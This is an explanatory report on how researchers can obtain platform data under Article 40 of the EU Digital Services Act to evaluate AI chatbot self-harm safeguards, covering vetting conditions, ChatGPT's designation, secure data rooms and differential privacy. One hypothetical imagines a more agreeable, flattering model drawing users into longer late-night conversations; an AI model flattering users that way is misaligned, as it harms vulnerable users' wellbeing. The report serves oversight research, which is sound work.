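Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data for studying systemic risks, such as illegal content and harm to minors, elections or people's mental wellbeing. The requirement applies to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union. Researchers may also study the effects of measures that companies take against these risks, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*. An evaluation of a self-harm safeguard would fit this purpose well.

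For data that is already public, researchers apply directly to the company. For internal data, they must apply to a national regulator to become vetted researchers. Many large platforms have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator decides most of these applications. Its page *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. Applicants must:

- belong to a research organisation
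- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the research
- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential
- ask only for data and time periods that the research needs
- study systemic risks or the measures against them
- publish the results free of charge.

Researchers can apply to the regulator in their own country, which gives an initial opinion, or directly to the regulator where the company is established, which makes the final decision. If that second regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose another way to meet the researchers' needs. According to the law firm Matheson, the Irish regulator can withdraw access if researchers no longer meet the conditions.

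Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe in *If at first you don't succeed* how demanding it is to request platform data. On October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened, their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar applied for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They received a rejection on February 19, 2026.

The application failed five of the seven conditions. The team sent documents in a language the Irish regulator doesn't accept, so it had not proved that its members worked at universities. The regulator also wanted more evidence on commercial independence, security, the need for the data and the protection of personal data in publications. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that researchers should treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

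The 114-day wait would be a serious problem for a study of a safeguard. If a company deleted its detailed records after three months, some of the data would be gone before a regulator reached a decision. Researchers would need the company to start preserving its records as soon as they applied, or preferably before the safeguard changed.

Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, though some concerned AI features. AlgorithmWatch, for example, asked Google for data on how AI Overviews affect visits to other websites. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports, based on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, that no application for internal data had succeeded by mid-September.

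Access to public data is further along, but it varies by company. According to researchers' own reports, summarised on snurb.info, X has rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters. The Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly over researchers' access. In July 2026, it accepted X's plan to comply and gave X six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

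Researchers whose application succeeds may still not get the records they need. The Act never defines "data", and platforms tend to take it to mean ready-made, anonymous totals, according to a summary of Annabell's *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026). Weekly totals may be enough for a difference-in-differences study, but a regression discontinuity needs individual scores. The detailed rules also require companies to document their data, including with change logs, as the Croatian regulator HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access* explains. But a log of changes to a dataset might not show when a company changed a safeguard.

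Bruns reports that researchers have also asked for data from the A/B tests that platforms already run. This could be the easiest way to get strong evidence, because the company has already assigned users at random. Researchers would need only the groups, the dates and outcomes that the company may never have examined. For instance, if OpenAI had tested a more agreeable model for two weeks, researchers could check whether the users who got it began to have longer conversations late at night.

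### Does the right cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations?

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The extra duties that come with this designation apply from January 2027, four months after OpenAI received formal notice, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. No request for ChatGPT's internal data appears to be public yet.

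It is not settled whether the duties cover all conversations or only those that involve a web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". The legal scholar Mast (2026) commented two days after the announcement, before the Commission had published its decision. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, he considers the classification defensible, partly because many people use ChatGPT as a search engine. He adds that risk assessments should consider how people in Europe actually use the service as well as laboratory tests.

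Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, who are only some of ChatGPT's users there. They think the DSA's duties clearly apply to search, but that it is still undecided whether they apply to the chat function. They argue that chat could be included because OpenAI must assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and the chat function may be one of those. The Commission's list of risks also includes users' mental wellbeing, which would be hard to assess from searches alone.

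A boundary between search and chat would be awkward for research. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that ChatGPT determines automatically when to search the web. A user might describe suicidal feelings for an hour and trigger a search only by asking for a clinic's address.

The set of conversations researchers can see could also change during a study. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 conversations about self-harm involve a search, and researchers have access only to those. If a new model searches twice as often, they will count 400, even though users talk about self-harm no more than before. The extra 200 may also be milder cases, which would make the average conversation look safer. Researchers could correct for this if they had the total number of conversations about self-harm, with and without a search.

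The right to public data would help less, because it would cover what is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which doesn't include other people's private chats. Applications for internal data would probably go to the Irish regulator, since OpenAI's European company is in Ireland. Researchers outside Europe can apply too, but they must study risks within the EU.

### Protecting users without losing the effect

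Companies have good reason to be careful with users' conversations, because a breach could hurt the people that safeguards are meant to protect. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and replacing a name with a code does little to hide the identity of someone who mentions their employer and home town.

Most of the designs don't require researchers to read conversations. A row of data for one user in one week might contain only a user code, a country, whether the safeguard was active, and the number of flagged messages. Clinicians would have to read a sample of conversations to check the classifier that flags messages, but they could do so on the company's premises, with names and places removed.

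Researchers can analyse data that remain sensitive in a secure data room, where they work with individual records on a controlled computer and can't copy them. Staff check every result before releasing it. The European rules allow this form of access. A data room suits regression discontinuity because researchers can look for bunching at the cut-off and investigate strange records. An independent organisation should run the room if possible, since a company checking research on itself could delay results it dislikes.

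Companies could instead answer questions with totals, but these can still expose people. If someone asks how many users in a village mentioned suicide, then asks again excluding users born on a certain day, the difference between the two totals may identify one person. A common precaution is to withhold any count below a minimum such as ten. For rare outcomes, this could remove most of the data from small countries.

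Differential privacy offers a more exact protection by adding random noise to each answer. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one person, and let M be the method that produces the answer. The method is differentially private with strength ε if, for every set of possible answers A:

P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ A)

With ε = 0.1, adding one person's record can make any answer at most about 10.5 percent more likely, so the answer reveals very little about that person. For a simple count, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, or about 14 people. A smaller ε gives more privacy but adds more noise.

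The cost depends on how researchers ask the question. Suppose 1,600 users in ten countries show signs of suicidal intent over eight weeks, and researchers count each user once, in the first week they do so. A 10 percent fall would be 160 people, so noise of 14 in the total would hardly matter. But if researchers ask for a separate count for each country and week, the average count is only 20, and each has noise of 14. Adding up all 80 counts gives a total with noise of about 126:

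14.1 × √80 ≈ 126

The noise is now nearly as large as the effect, so researchers should choose a few important totals in advance. If the same person could appear in several weeks' counts, the method would need even more noise to give the same protection.

If a study has only five deaths, noise of 14 would swamp the count whatever question the researchers chose. Raising ε to 1 would reduce the noise to 1.4, but one person's record could then make an answer up to 2.7 times as likely. A secure data room is better for outcomes this rare.

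Outside researchers can also write the analysis and have the company run it. The researchers register their plan, test their code on invented data with the same columns, and give the code to the company. The company runs it on the real records and returns only the agreed results. Nobody outside the company sees any individual's data, and the company can't quietly switch to a more flattering analysis afterwards.

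The company could still supply incomplete data or refuse to publish. An embedded evaluator could check that the code ran unchanged on the full dataset, and the contract could require publication whatever the result. Researchers would also need a way to investigate surprising results, because an unexpected jump might come from a recording error that no one would find without looking at the records.

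Companies also object on security and commercial grounds. Someone who knows a filter's exact cut-off and the scores of many messages could learn how to evade it. Researchers can publish the estimated effect without publishing the cut-off or the scores, and the company can give them each score's distance from the cut-off instead of the score. This risk is therefore a good reason to restrict who sees the data, but not to refuse a study.

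A log of model and safeguard changes contains no personal data, though a rival might learn something from it. A company could share the log with researchers in confidence immediately and publish it six months later, when most of its commercial value would be gone. In many studies of AI products so far, even a log published late would have helped researchers establish what had changed and when.
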